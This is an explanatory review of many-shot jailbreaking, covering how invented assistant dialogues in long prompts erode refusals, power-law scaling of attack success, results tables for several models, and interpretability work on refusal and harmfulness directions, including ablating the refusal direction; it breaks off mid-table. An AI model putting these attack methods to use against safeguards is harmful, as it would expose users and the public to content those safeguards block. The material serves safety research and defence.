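# Many-shot jailbreaking: do harmful examples in the prompt change what a model judges harmful, or only whether it refuses?

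## Refusal, harm recognition and learning from examples

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on language models trained to refuse harmful requests. The attacker fills the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers such requests, then adds a real request at the end. With enough dialogues, the model often answers a request it would refuse if the request appeared alone. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), which gave the attack its name, treats it as a special case of in-context learning, the tendency of language models to pick up patterns from examples in the prompt.

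Harmful examples in a prompt may lead a model to answer a harmful request because they stop it from classifying the request as harmful. Alternatively, the model may classify the request as harmful just as before, but the examples stop that classification from leading to a refusal. The answer alone does not show which change occurred, and telling them apart requires some background on how developers build chat models and how researchers study their internal workings.

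### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A model trained only to predict text won't necessarily answer questions. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book textbook, gives the example of a model that might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Developers fix this by training the model further on example conversations, which is called fine-tuning. This adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, until it replies that the capital is Paris.

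Those conversations follow a fixed layout, the chat template. Special tokens mark off each message and label its role as system (standing instructions), user (the person) or assistant (the model). The template joins the whole conversation into one sequence that ends with a marker opening the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The model receives earlier assistant turns as text in this sequence, with no separate record of whether it wrote them. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) point out in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that user turns in training may contain anything, including harmful requests and rude words, while assistant turns usually show good behaviour. A many-shot prompt departs from that pattern by showing an assistant that misbehaves turn after turn.

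Refusal comes from the same kind of training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of this training at OpenAI. In the supervised stage, the model imitates good replies to safety-related prompts. In the reinforcement learning stage, it writes its own replies, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Under the older scheme, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused, and the resulting behaviour was brittle. OpenAI's o3 received two prompts asking for the same pyrotechnics calculation, one worded as an engineering exercise and the other worded slightly more suspiciously. In its written reasoning, o3 treated the first as a technical problem and the second as a request for weapons instructions. It answered the first in full and refused the second.

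For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe reply now gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe, high-level answer can get more than a flat refusal. So with newer models, the absence of a refusal is weaker evidence of failure than it used to be.

Safety training can teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or just to refuse more often. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the same base models in three ways and measured both effects. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the share of 420 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 65.5% before safety training to 34.3% with plain imitation of good replies. It fell to 6.7% when the example replies also reasoned about why a request was safe or harmful, and to 1.2% with preference training, which shows the model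 a better and a worse reply to the same prompt. But refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful rose from 6.0% to 59.6%, 42.8% and 34.4% respectively. Since the model trained by plain imitation refused more than half of these harmless prompts, it had mostly learned to refuse more readily.

Google's Gemma-2-9B largely avoided this problem. Trained with the reasoning examples, it refused only 0.8% of the look-alikes, while its rate of harmful answers fell from 72.1% to 7.9%. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the first layer influenced refusal in nearly all their models, which they take as a sign that concepts of harm come from the original training on ordinary text. This evidence is fairly indirect, but if they are right, recognition and refusal have different origins, and it would be less surprising for one to fail without the other.

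### Refusing and recognising are separate measurements

A model refuses when it declines to do what a request asks. The presence or absence of a refusal doesn't reliably show whether a reply is harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives examples of replies that contain neither a refusal phrase nor anything harmful, and of replies that open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content anyway. The attack success rate, the usual measure of a jailbreak, therefore counts the replies that a judge finds harmful.

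Harm recognition means the model registers that a request is harmful, whether or not it then refuses. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) makes a similar distinction between assessing whether an instruction is harmful and deciding to withhold an answer. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, applies the distinction by judging every reply twice. One judge decides whether the reply withheld the help the user wanted, and the other decides whether it showed awareness of the specific risk, which gives four possible outcomes. A reply that warns of the danger and then helps still counts as recognising it.

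| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harm recognised | Genuine refusal | Help despite a visible awareness of the risk |
| Harm missed | "Blind" refusal, with no sign of why | Help, as if the request were ordinary |

A degraded model can still look safe to a single judge that only labels responses safe or unsafe, because the model may refuse requests without recognizing that they are harmful. Many-shot jailbreaking moves a model from refusing to complying, but it is still unclear whether the model recognizes the harm when it complies.

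Both rows of the table describe behavior seen in current systems. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screens, on tasks where the agent can recognize the harm only by connecting a fact about a person with the action it is about to confirm. Without a reasoning step, the agents did not mention the fact in 98.8% of the harmful runs. With a reasoning step, they often stated the conflict and confirmed anyway. Prompting the agents for a judgment when they confirmed lowered the rate of harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 with reasoning.

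The same experiments show why stated judgments on harmful tasks need a harmless comparison. When asked directly, the agents without reasoning called for a stop on 62–73% of harmful tasks, but also on 38–44% of the matching harmless ones. The first figure alone would overstate how well they recognized harm.

### Learning from the prompt

In in-context learning, a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. If a prompt lists "subject → matière", "look → voir" and then "wait →", a capable model continues with "attendre", though nobody has asked for a French translation. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the term, along with OpenAI's GPT-3, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically gave the model 10 to 100 examples, as many as its context window of 2,048 tokens could hold. Context windows have since grown to a million tokens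 or more, which makes room for hundreds of invented dialogues.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. The question is still unsettled. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible explanations, including that the model infers what kind of document the prompt is, and that in-context learning temporarily imitates fine-tuning.

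They also derive an exact statement of what examples do at one small component, the attention head. A head lets the current token draw information from the tokens before it, with weights that add up to one. When the prompt contains examples, the head's output *u* is

*u* = *w* *u*′ + *b*

Here *u*′ is the output the head would give if it attended only to tokens outside the examples, *w* is the share of attention that stays on those tokens, and *b* is what the head takes from the examples. The examples therefore add *b* to the output and scale down the contribution of everything else, including the request. If half of a head's attention goes to the examples, *w* is one half. The equation only restates how attention is computed, so it holds for both French vocabulary and harmful dialogues. It is consistent with the examples weakening a signal of harm too much for it to matter, and also with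 the signal surviving but being outweighed by something else.

### Reading a model's internals

A model keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the prompt, and each of its layers updates that list in turn. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Attention lets the model update each token's list using information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the last token of a request can carry information about everything before it, including any examples.

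A direction is a line through the space of hidden states that tracks some property. The standard recipe, which Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, apply to 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, is to average the hidden states of each group and subtract one average from the other:

*v* = normalise( mean of *h* over harmful prompts − mean of *h* over harmless prompts )

How far a new hidden state *h* lies along *v* then gives a score for that property.

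A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's hidden states. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes take little compute to run because the model has already computed the hidden states. An accurate probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

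Steering partly closes that gap. Researchers add a direction *v* to the model's hidden states *h* as it runs, giving *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, and observe how its behaviour changes. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In an illustration from their slides, they add the refusal direction when the model is asked for a cake recipe, and it refuses.

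### Three possible answers

With these terms the question can be exact. A shot is one invented question-and-answer pair. When a safety-trained model complies after many harmful shots, one of three things is true:

- (a) it no longer registers the request as harmful;
- (b) it registers the harm but no longer refuses;
- (c) some of both, in a mix that varies with the model and the number of shots.

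A new worker in a warehouse where everybody skips the forklift safety check might start skipping it too after a few weeks. They may have come to think the check is pointless, or they may still think skipping it is dangerous but go along with the others. An observer would see the same behaviour either way. Some cases are mixed, such as a worker who goes along uneasily in the first month but no longer sees a problem by the sixth.

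"Recognition" here means that the model's hidden states differ between harmful and harmless requests, or that the model classifies them differently when asked. When Zhao and colleagues refer to a model's "belief" about harmfulness, they mean which cluster of hidden states a request falls into. A spam filter's ability to separate spam from other messages doesn't show that it disapproves of spam. Similarly, none of these measurements shows whether a language model understands harm or cares about it.

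Studies of other jailbreaks have found both changes in harm recognition and suppression of refusal alone. Chua and colleagues examined hidden states just before the reply began. A persona attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. An attack that disguises the request as code suppressed both, which is consistent with a change in what the model judges harmful. Under a third attack, which rewords the request, the harmfulness signal fell and the model complied even though the refusal signal was active, so that signal alone cannot determine whether a model refuses. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports a pattern that resembles the persona result, in which the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is intact at the request but weaker where the answer begins. For many-shot prompts themselves, *Mitigating Many-shot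 Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the request's hidden state drifts to the harmless side, which gives some support to the view that the examples change what the model judges harmful.

### Why the answer matters for defence

Under (b), the model's internal states still contain a signal of harm that a monitor can use. Google DeepMind has put probes for cyber misuse into its public Gemini models. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a simple probe on the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak the model. The probe was nearly as robust as separate classifier models. The classifiers' errors overlapped more with each other than with the probe's, so the probe is worth adding. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2. It correctly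 classified 75% of prompts that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety model.

Training can also use the surviving harmfulness signal. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that activations along the harmfulness and refusal directions rise together on harmful prompts, and average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

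Under (a), the model has no signal of harm recognition at the request for such a monitor to read or for such training to tie refusal to. A defender would have to stop the examples from changing how the model interprets the request, or have a separate model inspect the prompt. Both methods might still work once the model starts replying. In the attacks that Chua and colleagues studied, signs of harm recognition reappeared while the model was writing the harmful reply, and their training method also covers those tokens.

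Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs do badly on long ones, and many-shot prompts are long. If a harmfulness probe stops firing after a hundred shots, the examples may have changed what the model judges harmful, or the probe may have failed only because it was trained on short prompts.

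## How the attack works and how its success grows with the number of examples

The chat template doesn't record who wrote an assistant turn, so the invented turns in a many-shot prompt look like the model's own earlier replies. The attacker needs only a way to insert assistant turns, not access to the model's weights. Programming interfaces (APIs) let developers insert them, but chat apps such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not allow this when Anthropic published its study in 2024.

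### From a handful of examples to hundreds

The attack began on a much smaller scale. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, tried between 1 and 20 harmful examples on four chat models. They took their test requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and averaged over three sets of examples. For AdvBench, they judged each reply with both a search for refusal phrases and a classifier model, and people settled the disagreements. The attack success rates for GPT-4 and two small open models were:

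| Examples | GPT-4, HarmBench | GPT-4, AdvBench | Vicuna-7B, AdvBench | Llama-2-7B, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 12% | 1% | 45% | 12% |
| 10 | 32% | 46% | 87% | 58% |
| 15 | 55% | 79% | 89% | – |
| 20 | 65% | 81% | – | – |

GPT-4 appeared immune with up to five examples, but with ten it answered nearly half of the AdvBench requests. The dashes mark prompts that were too long for the small models, which could read only 4,096 tokens at a time. Llama-2's long system prompt used up part of that limit. So in 2023 it was unclear how far the trend would continue.

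Anthropic's researchers extended it to hundreds of shots. They tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B, with most of the experiments on Claude 2.0. The study covers three quite different kinds of misbehaviour:

- Answering harmful requests. A model without harmlessness training wrote about 10,000 questions that break AI companies' usage policies, in four categories.
- Insulting the user. Here the questions are harmless, such as whether the assistant knows anything about Cantonese opera, and the shots show an assistant that replies with abuse.
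- Giving the malign answer to a yes/no question about personality, for example one that tests for psychopathy or narcissism.

For the harmful requests, the share that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully grew as follows.

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
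| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The judge was Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with about a dozen labelled examples. It agreed with human labels on roughly 98% of 2,000 test replies, so the rates of around 1% in the first two rows could be entirely due to labelling errors. The rates in the later rows are well above what such errors would explain.

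Anthropic says that the attack on Claude 2.0 fails completely at 5 shots and works consistently at 256. This describes the overall trend fairly but fits two kinds of request less well. For violent and hateful requests, the attack still failed about 60% of the time at 205 shots. For insults, its success rate passed 50% after only about 8 shots and 90% after 256. On the personality questions, about 128 shots were enough to make all five models give the malign answers at rates close to 100%.

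Anthropic saw no plateau in the attack's success rate, even when the harmful-request prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. The results support this well in three of the four categories. In the fourth, discrimination, the success rate rose by only three percentage points between 128 and 205 shots, so it may have been levelling off.

A separate group within the same team repeated the attack on HarmBench, using its own code and GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 produced the harmful behaviour in 31% of 200 cases. The best earlier attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on this model had a 2% success rate. The 31% may be an underestimate, because the kinds of harm with the lowest success rates were also the rarest among the shots.

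Only the first of the three kinds of misbehaviour involves a harmful request that the model could fail to recognise. A question about Cantonese opera is harmless, so if Claude 2.0 answers it with abuse, the examples can't have worked by making a harmful question look harmless. The same applies to the personality items, where the question is acceptable and only one of the answers is objectionable. Yet in all three cases the bad reply becomes more likely along the same kind of curve, so that curve can arise without the model losing its ability to recognise a harmful request. The examples might still stop the model from recognising the harm in a harmful request, and in all three cases they might stop it from recognising the harm in its own reply.

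### The power law

To describe the curve, Anthropic's researchers looked at the probability that the model assigns to a given harmful reply, instead of counting successful attacks. They used the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. It is 0 for a reply that the model is certain to give, and it grows as the reply becomes less likely. Averaged over many requests and replies, it follows the formula

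−E[ log *P*(harmful reply | *n* shots) ] = *C* · *n*^(−α) + *K*

Here E means the average and *n* is the number of shots. The intercept *C* sets how unlikely the harmful reply is at the start, and the exponent α sets how quickly further shots make it likelier. *K* is a floor that the value approaches but never goes below, however many shots the attacker adds. If *K* is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

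log(NLL) = log *C* − α · log *n*

where NLL is the average negative log-likelihood. This is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. It starts at a height set by *C* and falls with slope α. If *K* is positive, the line bends and flattens out.

A single run of the model on a 128-shot prompt gives a probability for the harmful answer at every shot count along the way, because the second answer follows one complete shot, the third follows two, and so on. The researchers then averaged over many shuffled sets of shots.

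To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, let *K* = 0, *C* = 8 and α = 0.5. The negative log-likelihood is 8 at 1 shot. At 256 shots it is 8 divided by the square root of 256, which is 0.5. Now suppose one defence doubles *C* to 16, while another leaves *C* at 8 and halves α to 0.25.

| Shots | *C* = 8, α = 0.5 | *C* = 16, α = 0.5 | *C* = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
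| 256 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 65,536 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.5 |

The attacker needs 1,024 shots to reach 0.5 with the doubled intercept, four times as many as before, and 65,536 with the halved exponent. In general, the number of shots needed to bring the value down to a level *L* is (*C*/*L*)^(1/α), so α has a much larger effect than *C*.

The difference matters because context windows are finite. In Anthropic's longest prompts for harmful requests, 205 shots took up nearly 70,000 tokens, or around 340 tokens each. At that rate, 1,024 shots would need about 350,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token window, but 65,536 shots would need more than 22 million. If a defence only raises the intercept, the attack can still work as long as the extra shots it needs fit in the window. Further safety training had roughly this effect in Anthropic's experiments.

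The formula has no value at zero shots, where *n*^(−α) becomes infinite, so the intercept is strictly the value at one shot (when *K* is zero). Anthropic also fitted a variant that avoids this problem:

NLL(*n*) = *C* · (1 + *n*/*n*_c)^(−α) + *K*

The curve is nearly flat when the number of examples is well below *n*_c and behaves like the simple law when the number is well above it. The variant fit the results on the psychopathy questions closely, even with few examples. But it has one more adjustable parameter than the simple law, and Anthropic acknowledges that this alone might explain the better fit.

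### A likelihood is not a success rate

The average negative log-likelihood and the attack success rate both measure how well the attack works, but neither can be determined from the other.

The simplest case is a one-word answer, as with the personality questions. Suppose every question follows the first column of the invented example. The probability of the malign answer is then *e* raised to minus the value in the table, which gives 0.03% at 1 shot, 1.8% at 4, 14% at 16, 37% at 64 and 61% at 256. A tester who asked 50 questions at each count would probably see no malign answers at 1 shot and about one at 4. The attack would seem to start working somewhere between 4 and 64 shots, although the probability has been rising smoothly from the start. This may be why GPT-4 looked immune at five examples in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. The main reason to measure likelihoods is that they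 reveal changes too small to show up in a count of successes.

An average negative log-likelihood also can't distinguish a model that is slightly vulnerable on every request from one that is highly vulnerable on half of them. If the harmful answers to two requests both have a negative log-likelihood of 5, each has a probability of 0.7%, so the attack almost never succeeds. If the values are instead 0.1 and 9.9, the average is still 5, but the model nearly always answers the first request and almost never the second, so the attack succeeds about 45% of the time.

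The two measures differ even more for long answers. On the four categories of harmful request, Claude 2.0's average negative log-likelihood stayed between roughly 400 and 560 for prompts of up to 64 shots. A value of 400 corresponds to a probability with more than 170 zeros after the decimal point. Yet at 64 shots the model answered about a third of the requests in three of the categories. Both results are possible because the likelihood is for one exact text of perhaps several hundred words, while the judge counts any harmful answer, whatever its wording.

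For long answers, some of the fall in negative log-likelihood probably comes from the model learning the style of the answers. In most of Anthropic's experiments, the answers in the shots came from the same source as the answers whose probability the researchers measured. After a few dozen shots, a model should be better at predicting the length, layout and favourite phrases of that source, even if it is no more willing to help. The success rates show that willingness changes as well, but the exponent for long answers may reflect both changes.

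### What changes the curve and what leaves it alone

Harmless tasks produce the same kind of curve. Anthropic gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 growing numbers of solved examples from six question-answering datasets, on topics including trivia, logic and common sense. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answers fell along power laws as the number of examples grew. The researchers take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning.

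"Some evidence" seems about right. Many processes produce power laws, and Anthropic's simplified model of in-context learning yields one in two different ways, so similar curves don't prove that the mechanisms are the same. If they are the same, it will be hard to stop a model from learning harmful patterns in its prompt without also making it worse at learning useful ones.

Larger models learn faster from the examples, at least on some tasks and in some model families. Among models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones had larger exponents and needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful reply. Anthropic concludes that more capable models may be more vulnerable. But in an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, the exponent didn't depend on size for two harmless datasets, TruthfulQA and the GSM8K mathematics problems, and larger models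 only had a lower floor. The same formula didn't fit the results on the psychopathy questions. It would be risky to extrapolate from these findings to models that are several generations newer and have had very different safety training.

The layout of the prompt has a different effect. Anthropic's researchers relabelled the speakers in the insult experiment, for example by swapping the user and assistant labels. This moved the intercept substantially but hardly changed the slope, which is the speed at which the model learns from the shots. They suggest that safety training covers unfamiliar layouts less well. If so, part of a model's initial resistance depends on the prompt looking like a normal chat.

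They also studied how a model's hidden states respond to unfamiliar speaker labels. They first used 1,000 ordinary conversations to compute a direction in the hidden states that separates the user label from the assistant label. Then they replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as the names of two fruits. Over the first few exchanges, the hidden states at these words moved along that direction until each word matched the correct speaker. These conversations had nothing to do with jailbreaking, so a change in hidden states as examples accumulate may only reflect the model learning the format, and does not by itself show a change in what the model judges harmful.

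Topic made little difference to the slope either. On Claude 2.0, the four categories of harmful request had similar exponents, even though their contents and starting levels differ considerably. If the model had to overcome a separate judgement of harm for each topic, it might learn some topics faster than others, so the similar exponents are mild evidence for one general process. The style effect described above weakens this evidence because it could also produce similar slopes.

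### When examples carry over to another topic

In all the results so far, the shots and the final request came from the same pool. Anthropic's researchers also tested mismatched shots, keeping the final requests in the deception category and changing where the shots came from. The attack failed when all the shots came from the discrimination category, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with deception shots.

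So a long run of compliant answers is not enough. If the model had learned only that the assistant in this conversation always complies, it should also have answered the deception requests after the discrimination shots. It seems instead to learn how wide a range of requests the assistant answers, and to apply this to the new request.

The full recovery is a favourable case. When the researchers repeated the test with each of the four categories as the target, leaving the target category out of the shots reduced success for most categories, although success still rose steadily with the number of shots. In the HarmBench experiments, shots from the same category as the request helped somewhat, mostly when there were few shots, but were not essential.

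Varied examples also worked better in a later study. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) kept the number of harmful examples at eight and varied how many categories of harm they covered. In the text version of their attack, going from one category to eight raised success from 26.2% to 41.9% on GPT-5.4 and from 27.5% to 43.7% on Gemini-3.5. Narrow examples did not fail outright on these models, whereas they had on Claude 2.0.

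The topic result is consistent with a change in either recognition or refusal. The discrimination shots may have made discriminatory requests look acceptable to the model without changing how it judged deception, or they may have taught it to stop refusing discriminatory requests that it still registered as harmful. Varied shots would then extend either change to harmful requests in general. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring harm recognition on the deception requests after discrimination shots and after varied shots.

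### Why the law cannot locate the change

The power law has the same limitation, and a little algebra makes this clear. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model either registers a request as harmful or doesn't. After *n* shots, let *h* be the share of harmful requests that it still registers as harmful. Let *a* be the share of those that it answers anyway, and *b* the share that it answers among the rest. Then

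share of harmful requests answered = *h* · *a* + (1 − *h*) · *b*

In the invented example, the model gave the harmful reply 61% of the time at 256 shots. This would happen if *h* = 1 and *a* = 0.61, meaning that the model recognises every harmful request but still answers 61% of them. It would also happen if *h* = 0.39, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, meaning that the model no longer recognises 61% of the requests as harmful and answers only those. Many mixtures of the two give the same rate.

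All three quantities can change with the number of shots, and the curve constrains only their combination, so fitting it more precisely wouldn't separate them. The intercept and exponent measure how resistant a model is at first and how fast that resistance falls as shots are added, which helps developers predict how long a prompt the attack needs. They don't show whether the shots weaken the model's recognition of harm or its tendency to refuse.

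### Success rates on newer models

Claude 2.0 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. More recent measurements are patchy, and most come from papers mainly about other topics.

In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested four models in their main comparison and two more only with longer prompts. They measured success rates without a defence as a baseline for their own, using Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Zhang and colleagues tested models that accept both images and text, with up to 12 examples. The table shows success rates without any added defence. The rates from Chen and colleagues are for their four main models on HarmBench requests, and those from Zhang and colleagues are for the text attack.

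| Study | Model | Shots | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 or 64 | 63.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 32 or 256 | 39.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 32 | 10.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 10.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 12 | 46.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini-3.5 | 12 | 50.5% |

The first two rows give alternative shot counts because Chen and colleagues contradict themselves. In their main results table, they list success rates at 32 shots of 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. In their discussion of longer prompts, they report that Llama peaks at 63.5% with 64 shots and that Qwen rises from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. Qwen's success rate at 32 shots could therefore be either 39.5% or 22.0%. A peak at 64 shots for Llama would also mean that adding shots eventually stops raising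 the success rate, which Anthropic did not see on Claude 2.0. The safest reading is that both small open models are clearly vulnerable, but the exact growth is uncertain.

The larger commercial models resisted the attack much better in that study. Even at 256 shots, the success rate was only 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. It is unclear how much the shots contributed to these rates. In the 2023 experiments by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11% of HarmBench requests with no examples, so a rate of 10% on HarmBench could mean that the attack had no effect. On AdvBench, where GPT-4 had started from 0%, the rate was also about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests some effect. But the models and judges differed between the studies, so measuring the effect of the shots would require the zero-shot rate of the same model under the same judge.

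Zhang and colleagues include a baseline with no examples. The attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 rose from 10.8% at that baseline to 29.2% with four examples, 35.7% with eight and 46.9% with twelve. On Gemini-3.5, it rose from 19.3% with no examples to 50.5% with twelve. The mix of examples also mattered. When only two of eight examples were harmful and the rest were benign, the success rate on GPT-5.4 was 12.2%, barely above the baseline.

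This is good evidence that harmful examples still influence models released in 2026, but it isn't a clean measurement of many-shot jailbreaking. Twelve examples is not many, and the researchers also perturbed the examples to make them more effective. With eight examples, stronger perturbations alone raised the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 34.6% to 51.6%.

The two studies also don't show that GPT-5.4 is easier to attack than GPT-4o, because they use different requests, prompts and judges. The judge alone can change a result greatly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to score attacks that use less common languages. A search for refusal keywords gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a model that followed detailed scoring instructions gave 2.7%. It is safest to compare many-shot success rates within a single study, where at least the judge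 stays the same.

Other researchers mainly use many-shot jailbreaking as a baseline for their own attacks. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), it succeeded 12.5% of the time on a Mistral model and up to 50% on three others. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) still uses it as a baseline in a study that covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Developers' statements about the newest models are less specific. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. In one set of OpenAI's jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result isolates many-shot prompts, so the improvement may or may not extend to them. OpenAI also adds classifiers and misuse detection, which may stop an attacker who gets past the model's trained refusals.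 Success rates measured on the model alone can therefore overstate the risk from the finished product.

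## Measuring harm recognition separately from refusal

To tell whether a model has stopped recognizing harm or only stopped refusing, researchers need a measure of harm recognition that doesn't depend on refusal. They have looked for one in the model's hidden states, starting with a direction that controls refusal. Researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness.

### One direction that controls refusal

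In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its hidden states at the template tokens that follow each instruction. For every combination of layer and token position, they subtracted the mean hidden state for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They kept the candidate *r* that best turned refusal on and off in a separate set of prompts while changing little else.

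To turn refusal off, they removed the direction from every hidden state:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r̂*) *r̂*

Here *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one, and *h* · *r̂* is how far *h* extends along it. If a hidden state had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). After this change, the models answered many harmful requests that they normally refuse. When the researchers instead added *r* to the hidden states, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

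The added direction may have produced that reply by making the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may only have made the model refuse, after which the model wrote a plausible excuse. The method for finding the direction can't distinguish these explanations, because a safety-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful instructions and answers nearly all the harmless ones. A direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions therefore also separates refused from answered ones. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction could represent "harm" or "danger", and said they called it the refusal direction because of its effect.

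Experiments by Arditi's group hinted that harm recognition and refusal had been mixed together. When the group appended an adversarial suffix, an optimised string of near-gibberish, to harmful requests, Qwen 1.8B's activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level for harmless requests. But they note that Zou and colleagues had earlier found a representation of harmfulness that such suffixes barely changed. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and Arditi's group tested a single suffix.

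Later work has also questioned whether refusal has just one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they differ, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal. These results don't settle whether a model still recognises harm when it fails to refuse.

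### Two tokens that sort requests differently

Zhao and colleagues found that models refused harmful requests much less often when they removed the template tokens after the user's instruction. This suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, so they compared hidden states at the last instruction token with those at the final template token before the reply (the post-instruction token).

Zhao and colleagues needed cases where the model answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones, so they collected four groups of requests without jailbreaks: harmful requests that the model refused, harmless requests that it answered, harmful requests that it answered, and harmless requests that it refused. The model behaved correctly on the first two groups, which they used to define two reference clusters of hidden states at each position. They then checked which cluster the hidden states from the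 other two groups were closer to.

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the last instruction token grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the post-instruction token grouped by whether the model refused. Among the neighbouring positions they checked, the last instruction token was the only one where harmless requests the model refused and harmful requests it accepted were grouped by harmfulness in every model they tested.

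They also raised an objection to their own reading, which is that the grouping at the post-instruction token might still reflect harmfulness if the model had by then come to see these harmful requests as harmless, and answered them for that reason. Clustering can't rule this out, so they turned to steering.

### The reply inversion task

The harmfulness direction runs between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is about 0.1, so the two are nearly at right angles. But adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell from refusals alone that the two directions do different things.

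The reply inversion task gets around this by making the word for "harmful" an affirmative one. Zhao and colleagues describe a user's request to the model and ask whether it could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A direction that makes the model see harm should push it towards "Certainly". A direction that only produces the language of refusal should push it towards "No". The examples in their slides have this pattern:

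| Request described | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
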